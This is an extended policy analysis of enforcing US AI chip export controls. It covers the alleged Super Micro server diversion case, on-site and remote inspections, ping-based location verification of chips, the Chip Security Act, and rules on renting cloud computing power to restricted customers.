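In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send AI servers to China. Fortune (2026) reported that the indictment did not name the company or its chief executive. The charges remain allegations.

According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the end user, and shipped many of them on to China in unmarked boxes. When the manufacturer's compliance staff came to audit the stock, they were allegedly shown thousands of non-working copies. The conspirators allegedly set out some of these copies again for a Commerce Department inspection, after using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald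 add that, according to the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

If the allegations are true, a correct count and matching serial numbers would have proved nothing. Inspectors need to choose for themselves which machines to switch on, and to check the identity of the people showing them round. The location was also suspicious, because the alleged display took place in a rented warehouse, where expensive servers generate no revenue. A buyer may have a good reason to store servers temporarily, such as construction delays, but BIS could ask for the construction contract and inspect again later.

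The manufacturer's audit illustrates the risk of relying on sellers to inspect their customers. Two of the accused, including a senior executive, worked for the manufacturer and could have known what its compliance staff would look for. An outside inspector would at least not work for the same company as the suspects.

Advance notice gave the alleged conspirators time to prepare. The Chip Security Act lists "periodic on-site audits" as one way to secure chips. Rehman, who has no legal background, argues that these visits should be random or at very short notice, because a predictable schedule lets owners remove or replace evidence. That is right, but BIS would also need host governments to agree to short notice.

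### Video, returned chips and private auditors

On-site visits are expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald propose several substitutes. In a remote video inspection, fixed cameras in the hall stream to the inspector. Each camera holds a digital certificate that identifies it, and another camera watches it for tampering. The main danger is AI-generated video that shows a full hall when the real one is empty. Asking staff to do something unscripted makes such video harder to produce.

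In an auditor-directed walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and follows the auditor's instructions, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack. This suits a small Frankfurt hosting firm better than permanent cameras. The auditor still depends on the employee and the camera's location data to know that the hall is in Frankfurt, since a hall in Vienna may look much the same.

A third substitute is to make the owner send in a few chips. BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would examine and return them. The short deadline is meant to show that the chips were already in the country.

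Having owners send chips to a consulate for inspection would not show whether the chips are kept in Germany or Austria. A courier can take a chip from Vienna to the consulate in Frankfurt overnight without a customs declaration. Requiring a named courier company would create a record of the collection address, but the owner could drive the chip to Frankfurt and post it there. These inspections may therefore help to show that chips have not gone to China, but they reveal little about which member state the chips are in.

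Avellar and Grunewald also argue that returns would add only a small fraction to the swaps that data centres already make, but this depends on the sample size. Asking for 59 chips out of 2,000 would equal more than six years of ordinary replacements at the rate they cite. A handful of returns would add little, but would usually not reveal a 5% gap.

| Method | Cost | Intrusion | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
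| On-site visit | High: travel and skilled staff | High | High, if inspectors test working machines |
| Fixed video cameras | Lower after installation | Cameras stay in the hall | Medium: someone could fake the feed |
| Auditor-directed walkthrough | Low | Staff film racks on request | Medium: depends on the person filming |
| Short-notice return | Shipping, spare chips and secure storage | Owner removes working chips | Disputed |

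Most of the ratings in the table come from Avellar and Grunewald, who rate returns as highly effective. CSET's researchers disagree. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with one of them, reports that mail-in and video inspections both failed their test for security. Of the methods they reviewed, only physical inspections and ping-based location checks passed, and the location checks were at least as cost-effective in every simulation. They would keep physical inspections mainly for following up leads. Video inspections and returns are vulnerable to the kind of deception alleged in the Super Micro case, so a clean result from either should probably only lower a site's priority for a visit.

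Avellar and Grunewald propose accredited auditors for sellers' customer checks, and these auditors could also carry out any of these inspections. They would be especially useful in a customs union, because a German auditor can work in Vienna under an ordinary contract. BIS already advises resellers to pass certain promises on to their customers. Those promises could include a right to inspect, so moving the servers would not require a new diplomatic arrangement.

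An audit contract doesn't bind a buyer who hasn't signed it, and a buyer who plans to divert chips can choose a seller that doesn't require audits. Auditors also have a reason to please whoever pays them. BIS could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself, paying them from a common fee and sending its own officers to repeat a sample of their visits.

### What nuclear inspectors can and cannot teach

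The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked nuclear sites for decades, using cameras in tamper-evident housings and choosing sample sizes with arithmetic much like that above. The most important lesson from its history for chip inspectors is that they could miss hidden chips if they visit only the data halls that companies declare. Avellar and Grunewald recount that the agency at first concentrated on individual facilities, which contributed to its missing Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. It later began to assess each country as a whole, drawing on many kinds of information.

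The comparison with nuclear inspections has limits. Nuclear material gives off radiation and leaves traces that inspectors can collect on a cloth, but a server removed from a data centre leaves no such trace. Nuclear sites are also far fewer than data centres, and governments accept IAEA inspections by treaty. Chip inspectors can tolerate more error, however, because eight missing AI chips amount to one server, while the IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb.

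Europe has a closer precedent in Euratom, the nuclear community that the EU's founding members created in 1957. Its inspectors have a right of access to civil nuclear material in every member state, and operators must report changes in their stocks. Material that moves from Germany to France therefore stays in Euratom's accounts even though no customs officer sees it cross the border. If member states wanted a chip registry with European inspectors, it could work similarly.

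## Verifying chip location remotely

A computer can check a chip's location every hour, as long as the chip is on and connected to a network, while an inspector can visit only a few data halls a week. The method with the most support, ping-based location verification, times how quickly the chip responds to a message. It can easily distinguish a chip in Germany from one in China, but inside the EU it often has to distinguish between places only a few kilometres apart.

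### How a ping check works

The check uses the secret key inside each chip, which also lets an inspector identify the chip on site. The designer keeps a matching public key, which can confirm the chip's signature but cannot produce one. Nvidia has included such keys in its data-centre chips since the H100 generation.

As in an on-site test, the chip has to sign a random number, but the number comes over the network from a landmark, a trusted server at a known address. The landmark measures the time between sending the number and receiving the signed reply. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

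The elapsed time limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and the message has to go there and back. A reply that takes *t* milliseconds therefore puts the chip inside a circle around the landmark with this radius:

maximum distance = 100 km × *t*

Real replies take longer than light needs to cover the distance, because cables make detours, routers briefly hold messages and the chip needs time to sign. These delays make the circle larger than necessary, so they can never exclude the chip's real position.

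The table gives straight-line distances from a landmark in Frankfurt and the fastest reply that a chip in each place could send through fibre:

| Place | Distance from Frankfurt | Fastest possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Trier | 150 km | 1.5 ms |
| Luxembourg City | 190 km | 1.9 ms |
| Nearest point of Austria, by Lake Constance | 290 km | 2.9 ms |
| Vienna | 600 km | 6 ms |
| Warsaw | 890 km | 8.9 ms |
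| Nearest point of China | 5,100 km | 51 ms |

If a chip replies in 3 ms, it is within 300 km of the landmark. That rules out China, Warsaw and Vienna, but leaves a large part of Germany, all of Luxembourg, Strasbourg in France, Liège in Belgium and a sliver of Austria. If the chip replies in 1 ms, the circle shrinks to a radius of 100 km and lies entirely in Germany. A second landmark also helps, because the chip has to be inside both circles.

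This test would probably expose the Frankfurt order if the servers went to Vienna. If the 2,000 chips had been answering from a Frankfurt hall in about 1 ms and then began to take 10 ms, BIS would have good reason to ask where they were. It would not have proof, because a chip still in Frankfurt could reply just as slowly over a bad connection. Timing can show that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away.

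### Trier and Luxembourg City

Suppose instead that Washington capped Luxembourg but not Germany, as the AI Diffusion Rule did. The German city of Trier is about 40 km from Luxembourg City, so light needs 0.4 ms for the round trip. With a landmark in Trier, a reply in 0.3 ms would rule out Luxembourg City but not the Luxembourg towns along the Moselle, the nearest of which is about 11 km from Trier. To rule out the whole country, the reply would have to arrive in about 0.1 ms, and the chip probably needs longer than that just to sign.

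Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from CSET, the Georgetown research centre, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A circle of that radius around Trier covers much of eastern Luxembourg.

The same reasoning works for any border. If a chip is *r* km from the landmark, the landmark is *b* km from the border, and signing and routing add *m* milliseconds, the reply proves which side the chip is on only if:

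*r* + 100 × *m* < *b*

With a delay of one millisecond, even a chip in the same building as the landmark has to be more than 100 km from the border to pass. Frankfurt is about 130 km from the nearest foreign territory, in France, so a chip there could barely pass. Luxembourg is at most about 57 km wide, so no part of it is more than 30 km from a border, and no chip there could pass. Germany's border with Austria has the same problem in places. The German town of Freilassing is about 6 km from Salzburg, and a company could claim to keep its servers in one while running them in the other.

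Ruling out China is much easier, because *b*, the distance from the Frankfurt landmark to the nearest point in China, is 5,100 km. Even with 30 ms of delay from signing and slow routing, a chip in Madrid, about 1,450 km from Frankfurt, could prove to the landmark that it was not in China. A handful of landmarks could rule out China for every data centre in the EU.

Along some stretches of the outer border, as along the Moselle, remote verification could not show which side of the river a chip is on. For example, it could not distinguish a chip in Narva, Estonia, from one across the river in Russia. But few AI data centres are beside that river, and BIS could visit any that are.

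According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier paper from IAPS, which also published Avellar and Grunewald's study, reliably locating a chip anywhere in the world still involves several unresolved issues, but showing that it is not in a restricted country is easier. IAPS thinks designers should probably add that ability to chips as soon as possible. The paper illustrates the method with real ping data for Japan and China, which are separated by hundreds of kilometres of sea.

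### GPS and network-based methods

Other technologies are precise enough to tell Trier from Luxembourg City. IAPS compares them with timing:

| Method | How it works | Precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | The device works out its position from satellite signals and reports it | 3 to 100 m | Cheap to fake, and signals may not reach a data hall |
| Network-based | The device reports nearby phone masts or Wi-Fi routers, or its internet address | 50 to 500 m | Relies on insecure public infrastructure, and usually needs an added antenna |
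| Ping-based | A landmark times a signed reply | 10 to 1,000 km | Coarse, and needs well-placed landmarks |

According to IAPS, someone can fake a GPS signal with about $200 of equipment. The methods precise enough to show which side of an internal EU border a chip is on are therefore the easiest for a smuggler to deceive. Only one method is hard to deceive, and it is too coarse to locate a chip that precisely.

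IAPS thinks GPS and network-based methods are probably good enough when the chips' owner is very worried about getting caught, for example because a regulator supervises it closely. A well-known German hosting company in Trier might reasonably use GPS, along with an occasional inspection, to support its claim about where its chips are. BIS should not accept the same evidence from a newly founded reseller.

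### Chips that do not reply

Timing checks can't locate a boxed chip because it can't respond to a ping. Avellar and Grunewald rate timing as highly effective and not invasive, but they note that it gives little visibility during shipping and warehousing. The Frankfurt distributor buys for stock, so its 250 servers might sit unplugged for weeks. A lorry could then take them to Vienna without any change in the record. The first sign of the breach would come when somebody there switched them on and connected them to the checking system.

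Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments they considered at high risk of diversion to China. This method suits investigations of a few suspicious shipments but would be hard to use routinely.

A smuggler can also leave the chips offline permanently, since a chip can train a model without an internet connection. IAPS suggests that regulators investigate chips that have stopped reporting. But a chip may stop reporting because it has failed, because the owner has put it in storage, or because it is in a data centre that the owner deliberately keeps off the internet. Missing reports can therefore help BIS decide where to look, but somebody still has to visit to find out what happened.

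For chips that do reply, timing avoids the sampling problem that inspectors face. A landmark can check all 2,000 chips every day, so it would detect 20 missing ones that an inspector sampling 59 would probably miss. The operator still needs an up-to-date registry of which chips should be in Frankfurt.

### Faking a reply

A company that wants to hide a chip in Shenzhen could put an ordinary computer in Frankfurt to receive the landmark's messages. This fails if the secret key is still inside the chip, because the computer has to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. Since a relay can only add delay, it makes sense to treat each reply only as a maximum distance. A system that located a chip by converting delays from several landmarks into exact distances could be fooled by a company that delayed some replies on purpose.

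Faster connections are a smaller worry. IAPS notes that private fibre can carry messages faster than the public internet. That would mislead a system that expects ordinary internet delays, but private fibre can't exceed the limit of 100 km per millisecond, which already assumes a perfect cable. Microwave links, which traders use between London and Frankfurt, do exceed it, because radio waves travel through air about one and a half times as fast as light travels through glass. A cautious operator could set the limit at 150 km per millisecond instead. That would barely affect the test for China, but it would make the test near Luxembourg even weaker.

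The most serious attack is to copy the key. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that somebody with physical access to a chip could potentially extract its key. A cheap computer in Frankfurt could then sign immediately while the real chip ran in China, and the response times would look right. The check proves where the key is, which is normally, but not necessarily, where the chip is.

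Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its hardware fingerprint instead of its key. In their small tests, this re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. That is promising, but the tests were too small to show much about how well a fingerprint would distinguish one chip among hundreds of thousands. For now, a state-backed buyer could probably extract a key, but a small broker probably could not.

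### The Georgetown study

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, the most thorough assessment so far, evaluates five kinds of method for verifying chip location by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping checks passed. GPS and network-based methods fell short on security.

The researchers' finding that inspections never beat ping checks on cost rests on more than 10 million simulated scenarios, according to Tavenner. For each scenario, they estimated each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. The result is partly to be expected, because a landmark can check another thousand chips at almost no extra cost, while an inspector needs another day and perhaps another flight. The comparison still depends on how often smugglers would defeat each method, and nobody yet has good data on that for ping checks.

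CSET is more cautious about location checks than many of their supporters. It thinks the checks would help by giving investigators leads and forcing smugglers to spend money on evasion, but says the methods have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. The researchers told Tavenner that the checks would deter some smuggling, but that nobody can know how much.

CSET advises BIS to let companies choose their own method at first and to consider a mandate after a testing period. It also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks, so that chip designers are not checking their own customers. European governments might accept the system more easily if the operator there were European.

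IAPS estimated that a simple software-based system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years, about as much as four of the Frankfurt distributor's servers. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", probably partly because it also has its central tracking body in mind. Neither estimate looks large beside the value of the chips.

### From prototype to Nvidia's own software

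*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, reports that developers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s. Such a demonstration shows that the chips can respond, but not how well the system would work if an owner tried to cheat.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence program, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia is also setting up a team for national security and global intelligence. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the program combines operating data from the servers with the delay in their communications, and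 it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not given a start date.

This was a considerable change of position for Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said on an earlier trip to Taiwan that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that the new requirement came as Huang prepared to face questions in Congress about export controls.

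A German hosting company that rented out the 2,000 chips from Frankfurt would probably have to install the program, but the distributor would not, and neither would a manufacturer or university that bought chips for its own use. The requirement is Nvidia's own policy, so Nvidia decides what counts as a suspicious reply and what to do about it, and it has a commercial reason to be lenient with good customers. A rule that depended on the program would need an outside party to see the results.

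### Objections on security, privacy and trust

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that mandatory location features would give attackers new ways into the systems that rely on the chips. Nvidia has made a related point with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely.

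CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill in Congress that would mandate such checks, answers that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area). The fund adds that ping checks use security features that advanced chips already have.

The fear of kill switches had some basis. In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist, planned a bill that would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. IAPS discusses disabling chips whose location nobody can verify. The current bill addresses this concern directly. New server software could still contain mistakes, but data centres accept that risk with every update. A check that only times a signature is better than one that also collects operating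 data because it adds less risk.

Owners may also not want to reveal where their computers are, and some deliberately keep sites disconnected from the internet. CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill would let such sites use on-site audits instead, and that companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are. IAPS adds that timing gives only an approximate position, which helps protect privacy. A large data centre's approximate position is hardly secret anyway, since the building needs planning permission and a large power connection. A registry of which company holds which chips would be more sensitive, though how sensitive depends on who keeps it.

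Of the objections to mandatory location tracking, European governments are most likely to share the one about trust. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents Nvidia and other American chip companies, argues that a rushed mandate "risks undermining global trust" in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, an NBC News report from June 2026. Several companies backed the bill in a letter that month, including GeoComply, which sells location verification and so has an interest in the outcome. The SIA's members have an interest too, but their worry is plausible. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and European officials who already worry about depending on American technology may not welcome a system that reports chip locations to the US government.

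Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or a group with ties to China, and its location doesn't reveal which. This is correct, and a good reason to control who rents computing power as well. A cap on Austria, though, depends only on where the chips are. The article also says that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. That claim is less convincing now that Nvidia's program covers more than 100,000 chips, though checking chips is easier when their owners cooperate.

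### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, sponsored the Chip Security Act. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that a bipartisan group of eight introduced the House version on 15 May 2025. It would have required companies such as Nvidia to build location verification into chips before exporting them.

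The Chip Security Act became more flexible as it moved through Congress. In July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed several acceptable methods: ping checks through a trusted landmark, regular on-site audits, certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, and any other method the Commerce Department approved.

The SIA still opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it that month. Rehman found that the committee's text gave the Commerce Department longer deadlines than the original, and assumed industry pressure was the reason. The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to require a security mechanism on exported chips, "to the maximum extent practicable" and using techniques feasible at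 the time. The SIA's objection is therefore weaker against this text, because the bill would not require anything the department found infeasible.

Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia doesn't believe the objection either. In an interview published on 12 November 2026, he told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement the measures. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. He has an obvious interest in the bill passing, but his account is easier to believe because Nvidia announced its own location requirement less than three weeks after the interview was published.

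Supporters have tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In June, Huizenga (2026) drafted an amendment to the House version that would begin with a Commerce Department assessment of possible mechanisms. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report carried by Senator Banks's office, stated that the Senate version would include the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and one other chip bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, compares the two.

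At the start of December 2026 the Chip Security Act was still a bill, and its best chance of becoming law that year was as part of the defence bill. Rehman expected the final text of the defence bill that month. Opponents wanted the chip measures left out of it. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), a November column by a former Republican congressman, argued that Congress could protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

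Even if the bill passes, it may not help enforce export controls that treat EU countries differently. The committee's text calls for mechanisms that can verify whether chips have gone to "destinations of concern". China is one, but Austria is very unlikely to be, even if Washington capped chip exports to it. A company could therefore satisfy the law with a system that proved its chips were somewhere in Europe, without showing whether they were in Germany, Luxembourg or Austria.

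## Controlling rented computing power

A company in Vienna that cannot buy the Frankfurt distributor's 2,000 chips may be able to rent them. A German hosting company buys the servers, installs them in Frankfurt and sells access over the internet. The Viennese customer uploads its data and software, trains its model and downloads it. An inspector would find every chip where it should be, and a ping check would place each one near Frankfurt, because the chips never move.

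How much it matters that Austrian companies can rent computing power from German hosts depends on the purpose of the American cap on Austria. If the cap is meant to keep chips from being passed on to China, renting is safer than selling, because the German host keeps the machines and can cut the customer off. If it is meant to limit how much computing power Austrian companies can use, renting defeats it.

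### Free movement of services

Customers, including those in Kazakhstan, can rent computing power over a network without open borders. A customs union alone doesn't make this easier, because it covers only goods. But the EU's single market also gives a firm based in one member state the right to sell services in all the others, which limits how far the customer's own government can restrict such rentals.

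Under the EU's e-commerce directive, an online provider answers mainly to the member state where it is based. Austria passed a law imposing duties on large online platforms, including those based in Ireland. Google, Meta and TikTok challenged it, and in November 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that a member state cannot impose such general obligations on providers based in another member state. By the same reasoning, Austria probably could not impose a general requirement on cloud companies based in Germany to identify their Austrian customers. It could ask Germany to act, or take measures against a specific provider on security grounds.

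Another EU law, the Data Act, requires cloud companies to make it easy for customers to leave and bans switching charges from January 2027. That is good for competition, but it also helps a customer that fails one provider's checks to move its work to another.

### When American law reaches a rental

For years, US export controls mostly did not cover rented computing power. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, as long as they could not download the software and received no controlled technology.

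BIS narrowed this position in a policy statement of 13 May 2025. It warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew that a cloud provider would use their chips to train AI models for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covered Americans who helped with such training. A Shenzhen company could still rent chips in Germany to train an ordinary commercial chatbot.

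Under a rule of 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips if the supplier knows that they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The law firm Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million total processing performance (TPP), which 760 H100s exceed at about 15,800 TPP each.

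The control still applies to the chips. If a data centre begins renting to such a customer after delivery, BIS treats this as a change in the chips' use, and the owner or operator must apply for the licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

Providers that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The threat can influence a German host without a German court's involvement, because the host will want new chips in a year or two. It is weaker against a company that plans to run one data hall until the chips wear out. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable, and providers that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions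 can cite those opinions in response.

Applied to the Frankfurt hall, the rules give these results:

| Who rents the chips in Frankfurt | Does the host need a US licence? |
|---|---|
| An Austrian-owned company in Vienna, all 2,000 | No |
| The Viennese subsidiary of a Shenzhen group, all 2,000 (31.6 million TPP) | Yes |
| The same subsidiary, 500 chips (7.9 million TPP) | Generally no |
| A Chinese online shop, 2,000 chips for product recommendations | No |
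| A customer working for Chinese military intelligence, 100 chips | Probably, if the host knows |

The first row is the gap in a cap on Austria, and the November rule doesn't touch it.

### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS regulated rentals abroad by treating them as a use of exported chips. It has a harder time regulating a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because those chips have never left the United States. A bill now in the Senate would give BIS direct authority over remote access, whether the chips are in the United States or abroad.

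The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the US Congress, would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most of BIS's powers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network connection from a different location. The access must be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent, and the Commerce Secretary must have determined that the use could pose a serious risk to US security or foreign policy. The negligence standard is broader than the "knowledge" the November rule requires, but the bill leaves the standard for criminal liability unchanged.

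The bill would restrict rentals only if BIS wrote regulations, and BIS would have to keep two congressional committees informed of them. But the definition applies to any foreign person, and it does not require the user and the chip to be in different countries. If BIS made the required finding of serious risk, it could therefore limit how many chips in Frankfurt an Austrian company may rent. The cap on Austria would then cover computing power as well as hardware. BIS would still have to find out who was renting, and European governments would probably object even more strongly than they did to the cap on hardware.

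The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, lists it as waiting in the Senate Banking Committee. Supporters were still campaigning for it in June. FDD Action, a group that favours tougher policy on China, endorsed the bill in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), which calls cloud access a dangerous loophole in export control law. The November rule has closed part of that loophole, so the bill is less urgent, but passing it would put BIS's approach on a firmer legal basis if a provider challenged the rule in court.

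### Remote users and the H200 rule

The most detailed American conditions on remote users are in a rule about selling chips to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. An applicant has to show several things about who will use the chips from a distance:

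- The Chinese buyer must check its customers rigorously enough to keep out barred parties, including military users, and the applicant must send BIS a description of the procedures.
- The applicant must list the intended remote users that are in, or have a parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers may pass on the weights of a model trained on them (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) to a user that BIS has not been told about or approved.

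Without the condition on weights, a permitted customer could train a model and send the weights to a barred organisation that never logs in to the chips. A check on access alone would miss this. The condition is also the hardest to verify, because a file of weights can fit on a portable drive.

The easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS would still presume refusal if the Frankfurt distributor wanted to re-export H200s to Shanghai, or if an exporter wanted to sell them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Vienna. A Chinese group may therefore find it easier to get permission for a data centre at home than for one in Austria. This makes more sense as a way to stop buyers avoiding the conditions by ordering through other countries than as a way to limit Chinese access to computing power.

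### A workable customer check

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a general version of such a check, which would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify every foreign customer. They would have collected names, addresses, means of payment, contact details and the IP addresses customers used to log in. They would also have reported foreign customers that trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks. The department took comments until that April but does not appear to have issued a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement, though the order behind the identity checks came from his first term.

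Lawmakers have since turned to a voluntary version. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reported in June that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar had introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers report suspected misuse to the department. Gottheimer said it would stop adversaries from "simply renting what they can't buy". Voluntary reporting helps only when a provider has already looked closely enough to suspect misuse.

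Suppose a new company in Vienna asks the Frankfurt host for 800 H100s for six months. The host asks for a company register extract and proof that the person signing may act for the company. It traces the company's ownership up to the ultimate parent, as a seller of hardware would. It also asks what the customer will do with the chips and whether it will let others use them, because the American rule covers indirect access.

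Payment checks are more useful for cloud services than for hardware sales because cloud customers usually pay every month. The host can require payment from a bank account in the customer's name and ask questions if the money starts to come from an unrelated firm in Hong Kong. It can also compare login IP addresses with the stated place of business. Customers can easily hide their IP addresses, so an Austrian login is weak evidence that a customer is in Austria, but a careless customer may reveal its real location.

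Small users do not need this much scrutiny. A student renting one chip for a weekend could pass with a verified payment card. Full checks might start at 100 chips, well below the legal threshold of about 760, so that the host already has a file on customers whose orders grow. The request for 800 chips comes to 12.7 million TPP, so it would need a licence if the parent company were Chinese.

After the contract starts, the host should keep running totals of chips and hours for each ultimate parent company, combining that company's accounts even if they look separate. The host's billing system already counts chip-hours, so it doesn't have to read anyone's data. A customer that said it would run a small translation service and then kept 800 chips busy day and night for a month should have to explain why.

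Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits", in which an outsider checks the computing capacity a cloud company has allotted to its customers. They rate the audits as medium in effectiveness and relatively invasive, and nobody yet uses them to verify compliance with export controls. They also suggested that, if BIS began to regulate cloud access, cloud companies could compare a customer's stated purpose with its line of business. BIS began to do so two months after their paper appeared. The comparison is as weak for cloud customers as it is for hardware buyers.

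An auditor could start by comparing the computing time a host's chips can provide with the time in its records. The 2,000 chips in Frankfurt provide 1.44 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the records show 900,000 hours sold to named customers and 100,000 lost to repairs and idle time, 440,000 are unaccounted for, equivalent to about 611 chips running all month for an unrecorded customer. The host could invent idle hours to fill the gap, but an idle server draws much less electricity than a busy one, so the auditor can check the records against the power bill. The auditor would then contact a random sample of customers and match their invoices to bank statements. These checks work well against a dishonest host but poorly against a dishonest customer, because the host's records will correctly show hours sold to a front company.

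### 1,000 chips for 30 days

American rules have often used 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for a very large training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it to set reporting requirements, and the AI Diffusion Rule used it to decide which model weights to control. Neither is still in force, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule removed the entry for model weights. California's 2025 law on frontier AI still uses the same number.

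To compare a rental with it, multiply the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed that real training achieves, and the time in seconds. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. Real training might achieve 40% of that, and 30 days contain 2,592,000 seconds:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 1% of 10²⁶. Even at full theoretical speed it would be 2.6%. Training on 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, would double both percentages.

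| Threshold | Where it comes from | When 1,000 rented H100s reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million TPP | November 2026 rule on remote access | At once: they total 15.8 million |
| 10²⁵ operations | EU AI Act, for models presumed to pose systemic risk | After about 290 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | California's frontier AI law and former federal rules | After about eight years |

A check that began only at 10²⁶ operations would miss important rentals. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, one of the strongest open models when it came out in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. A customer renting 1,000 chips uses 720,000 chip-hours a month and would match that in about four months. The H800 has the same processing speed as the H100 but slower connections between chips.

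The TPP threshold is stricter, and it is also easier to apply because a host knows on the first day how many chips it has assigned to a customer but cannot know in advance how many operations the customer will run. However, a capacity limit ignores how long the customer uses the chips, so a customer with 750 chips for five years needs no licence, while one with 800 for a week does.

### Splitting the work

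Suppose the Viennese subsidiary of the Shenzhen group wants 3,500 H100s. It rents 700 from each of five unconnected hosts, in Germany, France, the Netherlands, Poland and Austria. Each host supplies 11.1 million TPP, just under the limit, so it can honestly conclude that it needs no licence. Together they supply 55 million, more than four times the limit.

BIS anticipated part of this by also applying the threshold across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That description fits a single company that divides a customer's work among its own sites. It is much less clear whether the term covers five rival hosts whose machines a customer connects with its own software, and none of the hosts would know about the connection.

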